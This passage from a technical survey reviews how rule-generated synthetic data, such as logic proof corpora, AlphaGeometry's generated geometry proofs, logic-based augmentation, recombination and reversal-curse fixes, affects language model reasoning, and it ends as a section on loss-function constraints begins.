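Clark and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on RuleTaker. The models answered 99% of questions correctly, and at least 95% when the questions needed substantially longer chains of deduction than any in training. They also transferred well to two hand-written sets of rules and to paraphrased rules. These results suggest that the models generalised to new depths and new wording, but RuleTaker used only a couple of if-then deduction patterns and about a hundred hand-picked words. Zhang and colleagues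 later showed on similar puzzles that a network can get near-perfect scores without learning the rules.

Morishita and colleagues suspected that the narrow choice of deduction patterns limited what models could learn from such data. No dataset can list every valid pattern, because there are infinitely many. But in 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that a small set of basic patterns, the axioms of first-order logic, is complete, meaning that every valid deduction can be built by chaining them. For example, the syllogism "F implies G and G implies H, so F implies H" takes several basic steps. A model that has learned the basic patterns should therefore be able to reproduce any other. Their dataset, Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), uses about ten of these basic patterns.

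To test the idea, they trained T5, a text-generating language model, on 30,000 examples from one dataset, fine-tuned it on 300 examples from another, and tested it on the second. The table gives the percentage of questions where both the answer and the proof were correct. The data for the last two columns come from the same generator with the same range of depths, and differ only in the deduction patterns.

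| Tested on | No first dataset | RuleTaker | FLD, if-then patterns only | FLD, axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 70.1 | 92.4 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| RuleTaker's hand-written rules | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| FLD, if-then patterns only | 58.4 | 66.7 | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| Patterns from critical thinking | 71.9 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 93.6 |
| FLD, axioms | 54.7 | 54.5 | 67.9 | 79.1 |

Training on the axioms helped on every test, but training on RuleTaker did not help with the axioms. On the two tests that use other patterns, training on the axioms gave scores about 6 and 11 points higher than training on the if-then version. Results are mixed on tests that use only if-then rules. The two versions score within two points of each other on RuleTaker and on FLD's if-then questions, but the axioms version scores about 10 points higher on RuleTaker's hand-written rules. Even a developer whose application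 only chains if-then rules therefore has reason to try both.

On EntailmentBank, a set of human-written proofs about science questions, training on FLD's axioms did no better than training on RuleTaker. After fine-tuning on all of EntailmentBank's training data, plain T5 scored 36.8%, 31.2% and 6.2% on its three tasks, which increase in difficulty. With prior training on RuleTaker it scored 39.4%, 32.0% and 8.2%, and with FLD 39.2%, 32.6% and 8.3%. The gains are about one to three points, and plain T5 was given no other training to match the extra steps. Morishita and colleagues suggest that human proofs take larger steps than the axioms do, so one human step takes a long chain of basic ones, which their model was bad at building.

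### How deep the proofs should go

The model's trouble with long chains depended on the number of patterns. If each step can use any of A patterns, a proof of depth d can take very roughly Aᵈ forms. Two if-then patterns give about 8 forms at depth 3 and 256 at depth 8, while ten patterns give about 1,000 at depth 3 and 100 million at depth 8.

With if-then patterns only, a model trained on depths up to 3 averaged 53.9% on a test that went up to depth 8, and a model trained on all eight depths averaged 52.3%. Without either dataset, T5 averaged 35.6%. The model trained on short proofs therefore did generalise to deeper ones, though its accuracy was well below the 95% reported for RuleTaker, which scored only answers. With the axioms, the model trained on short proofs got 18.9% at depth 3, 1.4% at depth 4 and almost nothing beyond. Training on deeper proofs raised accuracy at depth 4 only to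 7.5%, because the model couldn't learn those proofs even when they were in its training data.

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gontier and colleagues (2020) trained language models on proofs about synthetic family graphs and found that they struggled with proofs longer than those in training. A sensible approach for developers is to train on the full range of proof depths the application needs, keep one or two greater depths for testing, and check accuracy at the deepest training level first. If the model fails there, testing it on deeper proofs adds no new information.

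In 2023, Morishita and colleagues also varied other features of FLD one at a time. Adding distractors raised proof accuracy on questions with distractors from 56.7% to 66.8%. Using complicated formulas, which combine statements with "and", "or" and "not", raised accuracy on such formulas from 46.0% to 66.8%. More varied wording made hardly any difference, with accuracy of 66.4% against 65.3% on varied questions. They attribute these results to T5's earlier training on a huge amount of varied English, in which people rarely spell out what "A or B" fails to imply or surround an argument with irrelevant facts.

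### Writing out the proof or only the answer

RuleTaker's models gave only a verdict, whereas FLD requires a proof. The proof is a better test because a model can reach the right verdict by luck or a shortcut. In 2023, Morishita and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten worked examples and then FLD questions. It got 52.4% of the verdicts right, where guessing gets 33.3%, but only 12.8% of the proofs. A T5 model trained on the dataset got 91.6% of the verdicts and 75.8% of the proofs right.

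Whether proofs also make better training targets is less clear. They give the model a signal about every intermediate conclusion and make it harder to reach a low loss by counting facts. But a question may have several valid proofs, and SFT penalises the model for writing any valid proof other than the target. Enström and colleagues found that writing a whole proof helped generalisation from one sampling scheme to another but hurt it in the reverse direction, while choosing one step at a time worked in both. The T5 model also wrote one step per call, so it had to commit to much less of the proof at a time.

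A developer can instead have a strong model write out the reasoning and keep only the solutions whose answers pass a program's check. *AutoLogi* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for logic puzzles, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on verified solutions from the 72-billion-parameter version. Scores rose from 22.7% to 27.3% on questions from a law school admission test and from 47.1% to 49.2% on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, but fell from 30.7% to 30.1% on LiveBench. The model's prose is more natural than a template's, but the program checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning can still get into the training set.

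### Large language models and invented facts

T5 was a small model even in 2023. In 2024, Morishita and colleagues tried the same approach on LLaMA-3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which had already read more than 15 trillion tokens of text. They enlarged FLD in several ways, and called the result FLD×2:

- It adds well-known theorems such as the syllogism to the axioms, for about 50 patterns in all, so that the model doesn't have to build each theorem from basic steps.
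- Its distractors leave out exactly what a proof needs. A premise "F and G" comes with a bare "F", for instance.
- Its vocabulary has about 100,000 words, up from 15,000, and the program combines them at random.

The examples are filled with random words because whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on its subject. This produces nonsensical facts, such as a hamburger that answers. If every example of modus ponens concerned the Earth and the Sun, the model could learn a rule that works only when "Earth" appears in the sentence, and it could answer many questions from memory without reading the premises.

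Each model trained once on 100,000 examples, about 0.1 billion tokens, to produce the proof and the answer. Morishita and colleagues tested the models on 31 benchmarks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. They left out synthetic logic datasets because models tend to overfit to the surface patterns in them. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmarks | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
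|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Natural language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Common sense and science | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| Average of all 31 | 47.9 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 64.4 |

The gains are largest on tasks most like the training data and shrink as questions depend more on knowledge, as one would expect if the model had learned some logic. Natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, needs both logic and knowledge. For example, the trained 70B model could conclude that a woman who is dancing is moving, which relies on a fact about dancing that no example in FLD×2 could have taught it. The model also improved from 84.0% to 95.7% on AbductionRules, where the task is to find a missing premise rather than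 a conclusion.

Morishita and colleagues ran the same training with older logic datasets, which partly controls for the amount of training. On the 8B model, PARARULE-Plus raised the average by only 0.2 points, RuleTaker by 2.2, the original FLD by 4.0 and FLD×2 by 4.1. All four runs had the same number of examples, so extra training alone can't explain the gain from FLD. PARARULE-Plus and RuleTaker have the same number of patterns, vocabulary size and range of steps, so something else must explain the difference between them. The improvements in FLD×2 added almost nothing to the gain from FLD.

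Removing features from FLD×2 one at a time helps show which ones matter for logic. The 8B model's score on the logic benchmarks fell from 52.2% to 49.9% without distractors, and to 50.4% with only two deduction patterns. Limiting every proof to one step lowered the score by less than a point. Neither shrinking the vocabulary to 100 words nor using a single wording for each formula changed the score. Invented words are well motivated in theory, but a huge supply of them seems unnecessary.

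Training on thousands of false statements may also make a model forget some of the true ones it knew, so Morishita and colleagues used Recall Adam, a training algorithm that penalises large changes to the model's original parameters. Training the 8B model on PARARULE-Plus without it lowered the average score from 47.9% to 43.5% and the mathematics score from 39.6% to 29.1%. With Recall Adam, the average was 48.1%. Developers who add synthetic logic to a general-purpose model should therefore retest its ordinary knowledge and mathematics.

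*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds arithmetic to the logic. The program starts from a question, such as the value of "cold" for Dave, and generates a rule that would determine it, for example that it equals three times somebody else's value minus nine. It then generates facts or further rules to satisfy that rule's conditions, continues down to the chosen depth, and works forwards again to compute the answer. Templates turn everything into English, and a language model rewords the text to make it more fluent. Rewording can change a rule's meaning without changing the stored answer, so the answer is less certain to be correct.

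They fine-tuned two small models on these problems and compared each with the same model before fine-tuning. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 52.4% to 62.6% on FOLIO, a set of logic questions that people wrote about Wikipedia topics. It also gained 1.6 to 4.2 points on three synthetic logic tests and an average of 0.7 points on six mathematics tests. Llama-3.2-1B gained 0.5 points on FOLIO.

The FOLIO gain looks like weak evidence. Llama's scores of 35.47% and 35.96% match 72 and 73 right answers out of 203, which suggests that the test has 203 questions. With so few questions, Qwen's gain from 52.4% to 62.6% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so it is only about two standard errors, and it is the largest of Qwen's 14 results. There was also no matched-budget or format-only control. This matters for Llama's largest gain, from 12.9% to 23.4% on LogiQA, where each question has four options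 and random guessing would score 25%. A model that starts so far below chance is probably failing to give its answer in the expected form, and the training may mostly have taught it to do so.

All these models are now old, and by 2026 developers routinely trained reasoning models on synthetic logic problems. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on rule-generated data improved answers to real questions that need several facts, even in models already trained extensively on synthetic reasoning data.

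### Geometry olympiads

The most impressive results from rule-generated proofs come from geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a small language model with a symbolic engine. The engine applies geometric rules and solves equations between angles, lengths and ratios until it can deduce nothing more. The engine can't add anything to the diagram, but olympiad proofs often depend on an added point. For example, if a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, one way to prove that its angles at B and C are equal is to add D, the midpoint of BC. The line AD then splits the triangle into two matching halves.

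The language model learns where to add points from the generator's examples. The generator draws a random diagram, and the engine deduces everything that follows from it. For each deduced fact, the generator traces back through the deductions to find the smallest part of the diagram that the proof needs. Suppose a diagram contains the triangle and the point D. The proof that the two angles are equal uses D, but stating the problem requires only A, B and C. The generator therefore moves D out of the question and into the proof, as a construction step. Repeating this over many diagrams produces worked examples of useful added points without any human proofs.

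Trinh and colleagues ran this on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. It produced about 500 million proofs, and 100 million remained after they removed duplicates. About 9 million of these included an added point. They trained the language model, which has 151 million parameters, on all 100 million proofs and then again on the 9 million with an added point.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000, close to the average gold medallist. None of the problems appeared in its training data. Only about 0.05% of the training proofs were longer than its average proof on the test, so it trained mostly on much easier problems. At test time, the engine first searches for a proof alone. If it fails, the language model proposes points to add to the diagram, the engine tries again with each, and the search continues from the most promising proposals.

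The engine runs throughout, so the training data deserves only part of the credit. These are the main comparisons:

| System | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Without the training on all proofs | 21 |
| Without the second training on added points | 23 |
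| With 20% of the training data | 21 |
| Keeping 8 proposals at each stage of the search, not 512 | 21 |
| Searching 2 steps deep, not 16 | 21 |

With the language model's proposals, the system solves 11 more problems than the engine alone and seven more than with the heuristics. Training on all proofs added four problems, even though the model never has to write the engine's steps at test time. This suggests that learning how the engine reasons helps the model choose points the engine can use. Sharply reducing the search and removing 80% of the data each lowered the total by four. With only 30 problems, though, differences of two to four are too small to rank these factors.

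Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, trained larger models on about 300 million theorems. They doubled the size of the diagrams and raised the share of proofs with added points from 9% to 50%. Their system solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, compared with 27 for the original AlphaGeometry and 16 for the new engine alone. However, they also changed the search and the language for stating problems, and made the engine more than 300 times faster, so the better data can't account for all of the gain.

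They also tested the language model without the search. Of 26 problems that need added points, it solved two when limited to its single most likely proposal and nine when allowed 32 attempts at each. So the network's guesses sometimes include a useful point, but it rarely ranks that point first, and the engine has to identify which guesses work.

If the engine can separate useful guesses from useless ones, almost any source of guesses might work. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* by adding random points, with no neural network. Their system solved 25 of the 30 problems. They credit the original AlphaGeometry with 24, because one of its published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line. Heuristics that prefer points where several lines or circles meet solved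 28. On a new set of 409 problems, with a comparable number of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 177, random points 204 and the heuristics 263.

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) also tested a system without a language model. It combined AlphaGeometry's engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 of the 30 problems without any training. Adding the algebraic method to the full AlphaGeometry system raised the total to 27. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry, which both use trained networks, have since solved all 30. TongGeometry, described in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), also trains on generated problems.

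Duan and colleagues' result doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's network learned nothing, because their random points went into a different engine that ran about 20 times faster and, unlike the original, could show that two differently defined points are the same. A fair comparison would feed random points to AlphaGeometry's own engine for the same number of attempts. The closest available comparison is Trinh and colleagues' heuristic baseline, which had the same computing time and solved 18 problems. The training data could therefore account for anywhere from seven extra solved problems to almost none, depending on how good the engine is. Researchers who pair a trained network with a solver should test the solver with random proposals before crediting the network.

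## Using rules to rewrite and extend an existing dataset

Many developers already have real questions with checked answers, and can use rules to derive more labelled examples from them instead of generating whole problems as in the previous section. The new examples keep the vocabulary and subject matter of the real data, but also its errors. If a rule derives five examples from a mislabelled one, the dataset ends up with six bad examples.

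### Deriving new answers from labelled questions

Suppose a dataset contains the question "Would the sun appear larger from Earth or from Mercury?", with the answer "Mercury". Swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the answer, so a program can add the new question with the answer "Earth" without using any facts about astronomy. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) call this symmetry in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*.

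They also applied transitivity to questions about causes and effects. One question is whether a tsunami would make wood more moist, and another is whether moister wood would mean more weathering. The answer to both is "more". The program joins the first cause to the last effect and adds the question of whether a tsunami would mean more weathering, again with the answer "more". It does this only when the first answer is "more", because the second question would not apply if the tsunami made the wood drier.

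These rules need little knowledge of language. Annotators wrote antonyms for the most common adjectives and verbs, and templates added or removed "not". Asai and Hajishirzi then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the enlarged datasets. As a control, they also trained it on paraphrases, made by replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. The table gives results as percentages on the development sets of WIQA, which asks how one change affects another, and QuaRel, which contains comparisons like the one about the sun. Development sets are held-out questions that developers use while building a system. A contradiction is a pair or triple of answers that breaks the symmetry or transitivity rule.

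| Training data | WIQA accuracy | WIQA contradictions | QuaRel accuracy | QuaRel contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 12.0 | 81.1 | 19.2 |
| With paraphrases | 75.2 | 12.3 | 83.3 | 14.5 |
| With logical consequences | 76.3 | 6.0 | 84.5 | 13.5 |

Asai and Hajishirzi's conclusion that paraphrases brought no notable improvement is true of WIQA but not of QuaRel, where paraphrases supplied 2.2 of the 3.4 points gained in accuracy and most of the fall in contradictions. QuaRel has only about 2,000 training questions, so almost any sensible extra data may help there.

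The gains were much larger when labelled data were scarce. With a fifth of the training questions, logical consequences raised accuracy from 61.1% to 72.1% on WIQA and from 56.4% to 69.3% on QuaRel.

The biggest change in consistency came on HotpotQA, where the model picks an answer out of a passage. RoBERTa contradicted itself on 65.2% of the tested pairs, often by giving the same answer to a comparison and to its opposite. Adding 3,538 derived questions to about 90,000 original ones cut this to 6.3%, while the ordinary score rose only from 75.5 to 78.0. So the model learned to handle opposites in questions it had not seen. But the same rules define both the new training questions and the contradictions, so this isn't evidence that it learned any other logic.

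Contraposition turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", which is hard to do by swapping words. Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*, convert a sentence into a graph of its meaning, change the graph using a law of logic, and turn the result back into text. *FOLBench* (2026), a set of measures for comparing the logic of two texts, includes examples of the output. "If Alan is little, then the crocodile is not small" becomes "Alan isn't little or a crocodile isn't small." The logic is right, since each sentence is false only if Alan is little and the crocodile is small. But "the crocodile" has become "a crocodile", which no law of logic justifies. Errors like this arise in the conversion to and from English, even when the rule is correct.

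The data also contain pairs that are not equivalent, and the model is trained to tell the two kinds apart. *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) had already added examples that look similar but differ in logic, for example by a negation. In *LFC-DA* (2025), a program searches for formulas that a set of logical rules allows, and a language model only writes them out as text.

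All three projects report better scores on benchmarks of logical reading comprehension, and Bao and colleagues reached the top of the leaderboard for one of them, ReClor. These gains are in-distribution, and scores on such benchmarks can overstate how well a model reasons. The thesis *Developing And Assessing Language Models For Logical Reasoning Over Natural Language* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well on ReClor and the similar LogiQA, but worse after trivial changes such as shuffling the answer options.

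### Swapping parts between examples

Recombination relies on a more general idea than symmetry and transitivity, which depend on the meaning of particular words. The idea is that the parts of a sentence contribute to its meaning independently. *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Jia and Liang, 2016) applied it to translating questions into database queries. The paper's GeoQuery data pair 600 training questions about US geography, such as "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?", with queries.

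The program finds "texas" in both the question and its query, and replaces both with a slot for a state. It does the same for "ohio". Putting "ohio" into the first slot gives "what states border ohio?" and the correct query. The templates and fillers form a synchronous grammar, in which each rule rewrites the question and the query together.

Whole phrases can fill slots too. "States border texas" describes a set of states, so the program can produce "what is the highest mountain in states border texas?" The English is clumsy, but the query paired with it is correct. A third operation joins unrelated examples end to end, which adds no knowledge about language.

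Using all three operations raised accuracy on GeoQuery's ordinary test from 85.0% to 89.3%. On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, the best combination raised it from 76.3% to 83.3%. Some of the ATIS gain had little to do with grammar, because just joining pairs of examples end to end reached 79.0%, almost the same as swapping entities (79.9%). In Jia and Liang's experiments on artificial data, longer examples helped more than short ones, even though the test set contained only short ones, and newly generated examples helped more than recombined ones.

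Jia and Liang tested only on ordinary splits. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) also used a harder split of GeoQuery, in which the training and test sets share no query structures once names are masked. Jia and Liang's method gained five points on the ordinary split, but on the harder one it scored 61%, against 62% without augmentation.

Andreas's own method, GECA, needs no grammar. If two fragments appear in the same surroundings anywhere in the data, GECA treats them as interchangeable everywhere. From "The cat sang", "The wug sang" and "The cat daxed", it derives "The wug daxed". This rule doesn't hold for language in general. A word like "record" can be a noun or a verb, so the rule would treat nouns and verbs as interchangeable. It works well within a narrow subject, though. Andreas checked 100 generated GeoQuery examples by hand and judged 98% of them to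 have the right meaning, but only 51% of the sentences generated for language modelling made sense.

He also tried GECA on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "walk left twice", which a network must translate into a sequence of actions. In one split, the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, and the test uses it in longer commands. A recurrent network, an older type than the transformer, got 0% of these right. Because "walk" and "jump" can both stand alone, GECA replaced "walk" with "jump" in longer commands, producing examples such as "jump left twice". Adding 395 of these examples to the original 12,620 raised accuracy to 87%.

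*Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) returned to grammars, but had a program find the rules. The program starts with one rule for each training example, then replaces rules with smaller, reusable ones whenever this gives a shorter grammar that still fits the data. From commands like "jump twice and walk", it can learn that "X twice" means doing X two times and "X and Y" means doing X then Y. Twenty rules are enough for SCAN. The program also learns how likely each rule is in each context, then samples 100,000 new examples. Qiu and colleagues trained T5 on a roughly equal mix of original and sampled data.

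The table compares accuracy on ordinary and compositional tests. Each cell gives the percentage before and after augmentation. SMCalFlow-CS contains requests about calendars and company staff. Its compositional test uses requests that combine the two, such as "create an event with my manager", and its training set includes only 32 of these.

| Method and data | Ordinary test | Compositional test |
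|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang's method, GeoQuery | 76 → 81 | 62 → 61 |
| GECA, GeoQuery | 76 → 78 | 62 → 65 |
| GECA, GeoQuery with SQL queries | 68 → 68 | 39 → 49 |
| GECA, SCHOLAR with SQL queries | 57 → 56 | 3 → 3 |
| Qiu and colleagues, GeoQuery, new query templates | 92.9 → 93.3 | 84.8 → 89.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues, GeoQuery, split by length | 92.9 → 93.3 | 41.8 → 67.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues, SMCalFlow-CS | 85.2 → 84.0 | 59.0 → 70.4 |

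Augmentation barely changed most of the ordinary scores, so a developer who tested the method only on a random split would have rejected it. The quality of the recombination also matters. When Qiu and colleagues augmented T5's training data with GECA examples instead, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 82.8% on new query templates and rose only to 45.8% on the length split.

### Writing out what the facts imply

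A model that has to recall facts from training, rather than read them in a passage, can miss even very simple consequences of those facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asked about them in both directions. When the training text put the description first, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that also started from the description. When the training text put the name first, it almost never gave the right name from the description, and assigned that name no higher probability than a random one.

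This happens partly because a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Training on "Ana is Ben's parent" teaches it to predict "Ben" after "Ana", but not "Ana" after "Ben". The model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so it has learned the logic.

A program can add the missing sentence, "Ben's parent is Ana", if it knows the relation and its inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that it is wrong to swap the two ends of a sentence without considering the relation. The inverse of "is the parent of" is "is the child of", and "Ana is a doctor" does not imply "a doctor is Ana".

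Ordinary documents come without a list of relations and inverses, so several groups have used a language model to draw the inferences. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024), the model is prompted to write statements that follow from a starting statement and statements that contradict it, and to estimate how likely each one is to be true. A program chooses the most probable set of truth values consistent with the implications and contradictions, and the model is then trained on the statements marked true.

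Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the starting statement "Ana is Ben's parent", 0.2 to the implied statement "Ben is Ana's child", and 0.9 to the contradictory statement "Ana is Ben's child". If the starting statement is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradictory one false, so the product is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the starting statement is false, the most probable choice is that the implied statement is also false and the contradictory one is true, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore rejects the starting statement and trains the model on "Ana is Ben's child". Symbolic logic guarantees that the chosen statements are consistent with each other, but they can still be false if the model's beliefs are mistaken. For facts from a trusted source, Akyürek and colleagues fix the starting statement as true and discard whatever conflicts with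 it.

With no trusted facts, the method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy at judging claims in the CREAK dataset from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached 77.5%. When the method started from the training facts, accuracy on reversed questions about celebrities and their parents rose to 48.3%, compared with 2.2% after plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On the other two kinds of reversal, accuracy reached only 10.7% and 15.7%.

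Inferences that took more steps were harder. MQuAKE questions combine a changed fact, such as who holds an office, with others, such as who that person's spouse is. Akyürek and colleagues had the model recall related facts before drawing implications. With ten changed facts, this method reached 41.7% accuracy against 0.7% for plain fine-tuning, though each run had only about 30 questions. With 1,000 changed facts, it reached 12.3%, or 15.4% when simpler implications were added, against 4.1% for plain fine-tuning.

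Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had a language model rewrite each sentence in other forms, with reversals among the examples in the prompt. They also gave it the whole training set together with one document at a time and asked for every consequence it could find. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original and added text, without the consistency check. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, plain fine-tuning had almost zero accuracy on reversals. Fine-tuning with the added inferences reached nearly 100%, about the same as putting the entire dataset in the prompt.

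Their larger test described 110 categories of animals and objects in invented words, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. For example, the model might be trained on documents in which gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then tested on whether gruds are rony. The added inferences improved results on reversals, on two-step inferences like this one, and on reworded training facts, which need no inference. Accuracy stayed low on the hardest questions, which concerned categories for which the training data gave only the parent category.

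Plain fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in this richer dataset. Other facts can help a model infer the answer. For example, if eagles have wings, they are probably birds, regardless of whether the training sentence mentions birds or eagles first. Tests on isolated facts may therefore exaggerate how badly models reverse facts in connected text.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) also asks a model to list a passage's direct and indirect implications. It trains on each line separately, dropping the first line of GPT-4.1's lists because it was often filler like "Sure, here is the list". Neither procedure proves that the implications are valid.

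### Whether the new data contained the test

If a program adds the reversal of every fact to the training data and the test consists of those reversals, a perfect score shows only that the model remembered its training data. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that a version of their method tailored to the reversal benchmark could trivially regenerate all the test examples. They used a general prompt to avoid this, but it still requests implications, which include reversals. Lampinen and colleagues' prompt shows the model how to write reversals, so their near-perfect scores on the celebrities are best read as evidence that the added data contained the tested reversals.

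Recombination can generate training examples that are also in the test set, and researchers can count these. Andreas found that GECA had generated 5% of the test examples for "jump" in SCAN, and 1% of those in a second SCAN split, where accuracy rose from 0% to 82%. Copying can't explain such large gains. The GeoQuery result is less clear. With SQL queries, GECA generated an additional 9% of the compositional test examples. If the network got all of these right, and would otherwise have got about 39% of them right, they account for roughly half of the ten-point gain. On SCHOLAR, GECA generated none of the compositional test examples and brought no gain.

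Counting whole examples can miss overlap with the test set when only the outputs match. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) counts inputs and outputs separately. On SCAN's length split, sampling evenly from a grammar reproduced only 9.6% of the test commands but every test action sequence. On COGS, which pairs sentences with logical forms, the same sampling reproduced no test sentences and 0.2% of the logical forms. A near-perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence of generalisation on the SCAN split than on COGS.

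Qiu and colleagues used a better check, measuring accuracy separately on test inputs that their grammar can't produce. The real datasets contain such questions because people use words and constructions that the grammar doesn't cover, and none of these questions could have been in the sampled data.

| Test | Inputs the grammar covers | T5 on the other inputs | T5 with samples on the other inputs |
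|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 61.0% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| GeoQuery, split by length | 29.0% | 35.4% | 61.3% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 mixed requests in training | 6.6% | 33.4% | 50.1% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32 mixed requests in training | 13.0% | 56.7% | 67.8% |

These gains of 5 to 26 points are the best evidence in this section that rule-made examples can improve performance on cases they don't include. The sampled data contained longer queries and more mixed requests than the original data, so the model had practised the general kind of question, but it had not seen these particular questions or anything the grammar could turn into them.

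For reversals, the equivalent check is to include both directions of some facts in the training data, and then test the reversal of facts that appear in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues included an extra set of facts in both orders, hoping that the model would learn the pattern, but reversal accuracy on the remaining facts stayed near zero. The extra set had only 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, made the pattern much easier to learn. They paired random code names and trained on every pair forwards and half of them backwards. When they tested the other half backwards, the model with standard training scored 0%.

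They then added a copy of each training sentence with its word order reversed and its names kept whole, roughly "parent Ben is Ana" for "Ana is Ben parent". Accuracy on the held-out half rose to 100%, even for names five words long. The test sentences were not in the training data, so the model did transfer something from reversed text to normal text, but it had already been trained to produce the first name after the second for every pair in the test. The method was less effective on real text, where a model with 1.4 billion parameters had to name a celebrity when given the name of a parent. It succeeded within ten attempts for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% after standard training with the same amount of computation.

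Two 2026 papers also support the view that models mainly need to see each fact in both directions. In controlled experiments on knowledge-graph data, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that showing both orders in training largely removes reversal failures, and attributes the failures to word order, not to trouble understanding inverse relations. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines models that pass reversal tests after being trained to fill in hidden words. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if they had stored two separate facts. When training never hid the first name, so the model never had to predict it, reversal accuracy was 0%.

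Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the added text could not give away the answers. They invented a version of differentiation called "derivatoids" and tested the model on combinations of functions that were absent from training. A program added a note to each training example that named the types of function involved, which created no new combinations. The notes helped when the model trained on eight examples, but less so with four. Random remarks about mathematics did not help, nor did notes placed after the answer. The model may therefore have benefited from writing the note before it answered, in which case the gain would have come more from reasoning at test time than from better learning.

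To check whether a model has learned a rule, a developer can exclude some facts from the augmentation before it begins. *Latent learning* (2025) uses such a split, with 19,800 reversals in the training data and 200 held out. The held-out facts must still appear in their original direction, since the model can't reverse a fact it has never seen. The developer should also test the model on reversals that were in the training data. If it scores 95% on those and 5% on the held-out ones, it has stored the reversals without learning the rule, and the developer will have to repeat the augmentation for every new fact.

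## Adding logical constraints to the loss function

Knowledge can also enter training without becoming text. The developer writes a constraint as a formula over the network's output probabilities, and training minimises

total loss = task loss + w × violation penalty.

This is Abu-Mostafa's weighted sum with a single constraint, and the weight w sets the balance between the ordinary loss and the penalty. Because the penalty needs no labels, training can also use unlabelled inputs, which are usually much cheaper to collect. The logical formula has to refer to particular outputs, which is easy for a classifier with one output per label but harder for a language model, which can express the same statement in many ways.

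### Choosing the weight

Developers mostly choose w by trial and error. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, tried 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 when they added rules to models that compare sentences. Values a factor of ten apart are a sensible starting point. The developer should record accuracy and violations separately for each value, because a weight that removes nearly all violations can also lower accuracy. A good weight for one penalty may be useless for another, since some penalties never exceed 1 and others have no upper limit.

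Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, learn the constraint's weight during training instead of setting it by hand. They treat the amount of violation as a random quantity that should be zero, with a spread δ that training adjusts. The penalty is roughly the squared violation divided by 2δ², plus log δ. The log δ term prevents training from reducing the penalty simply by making δ huge. As violations become smaller, δ shrinks, so the constraint counts for more later in training.

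### The semantic loss

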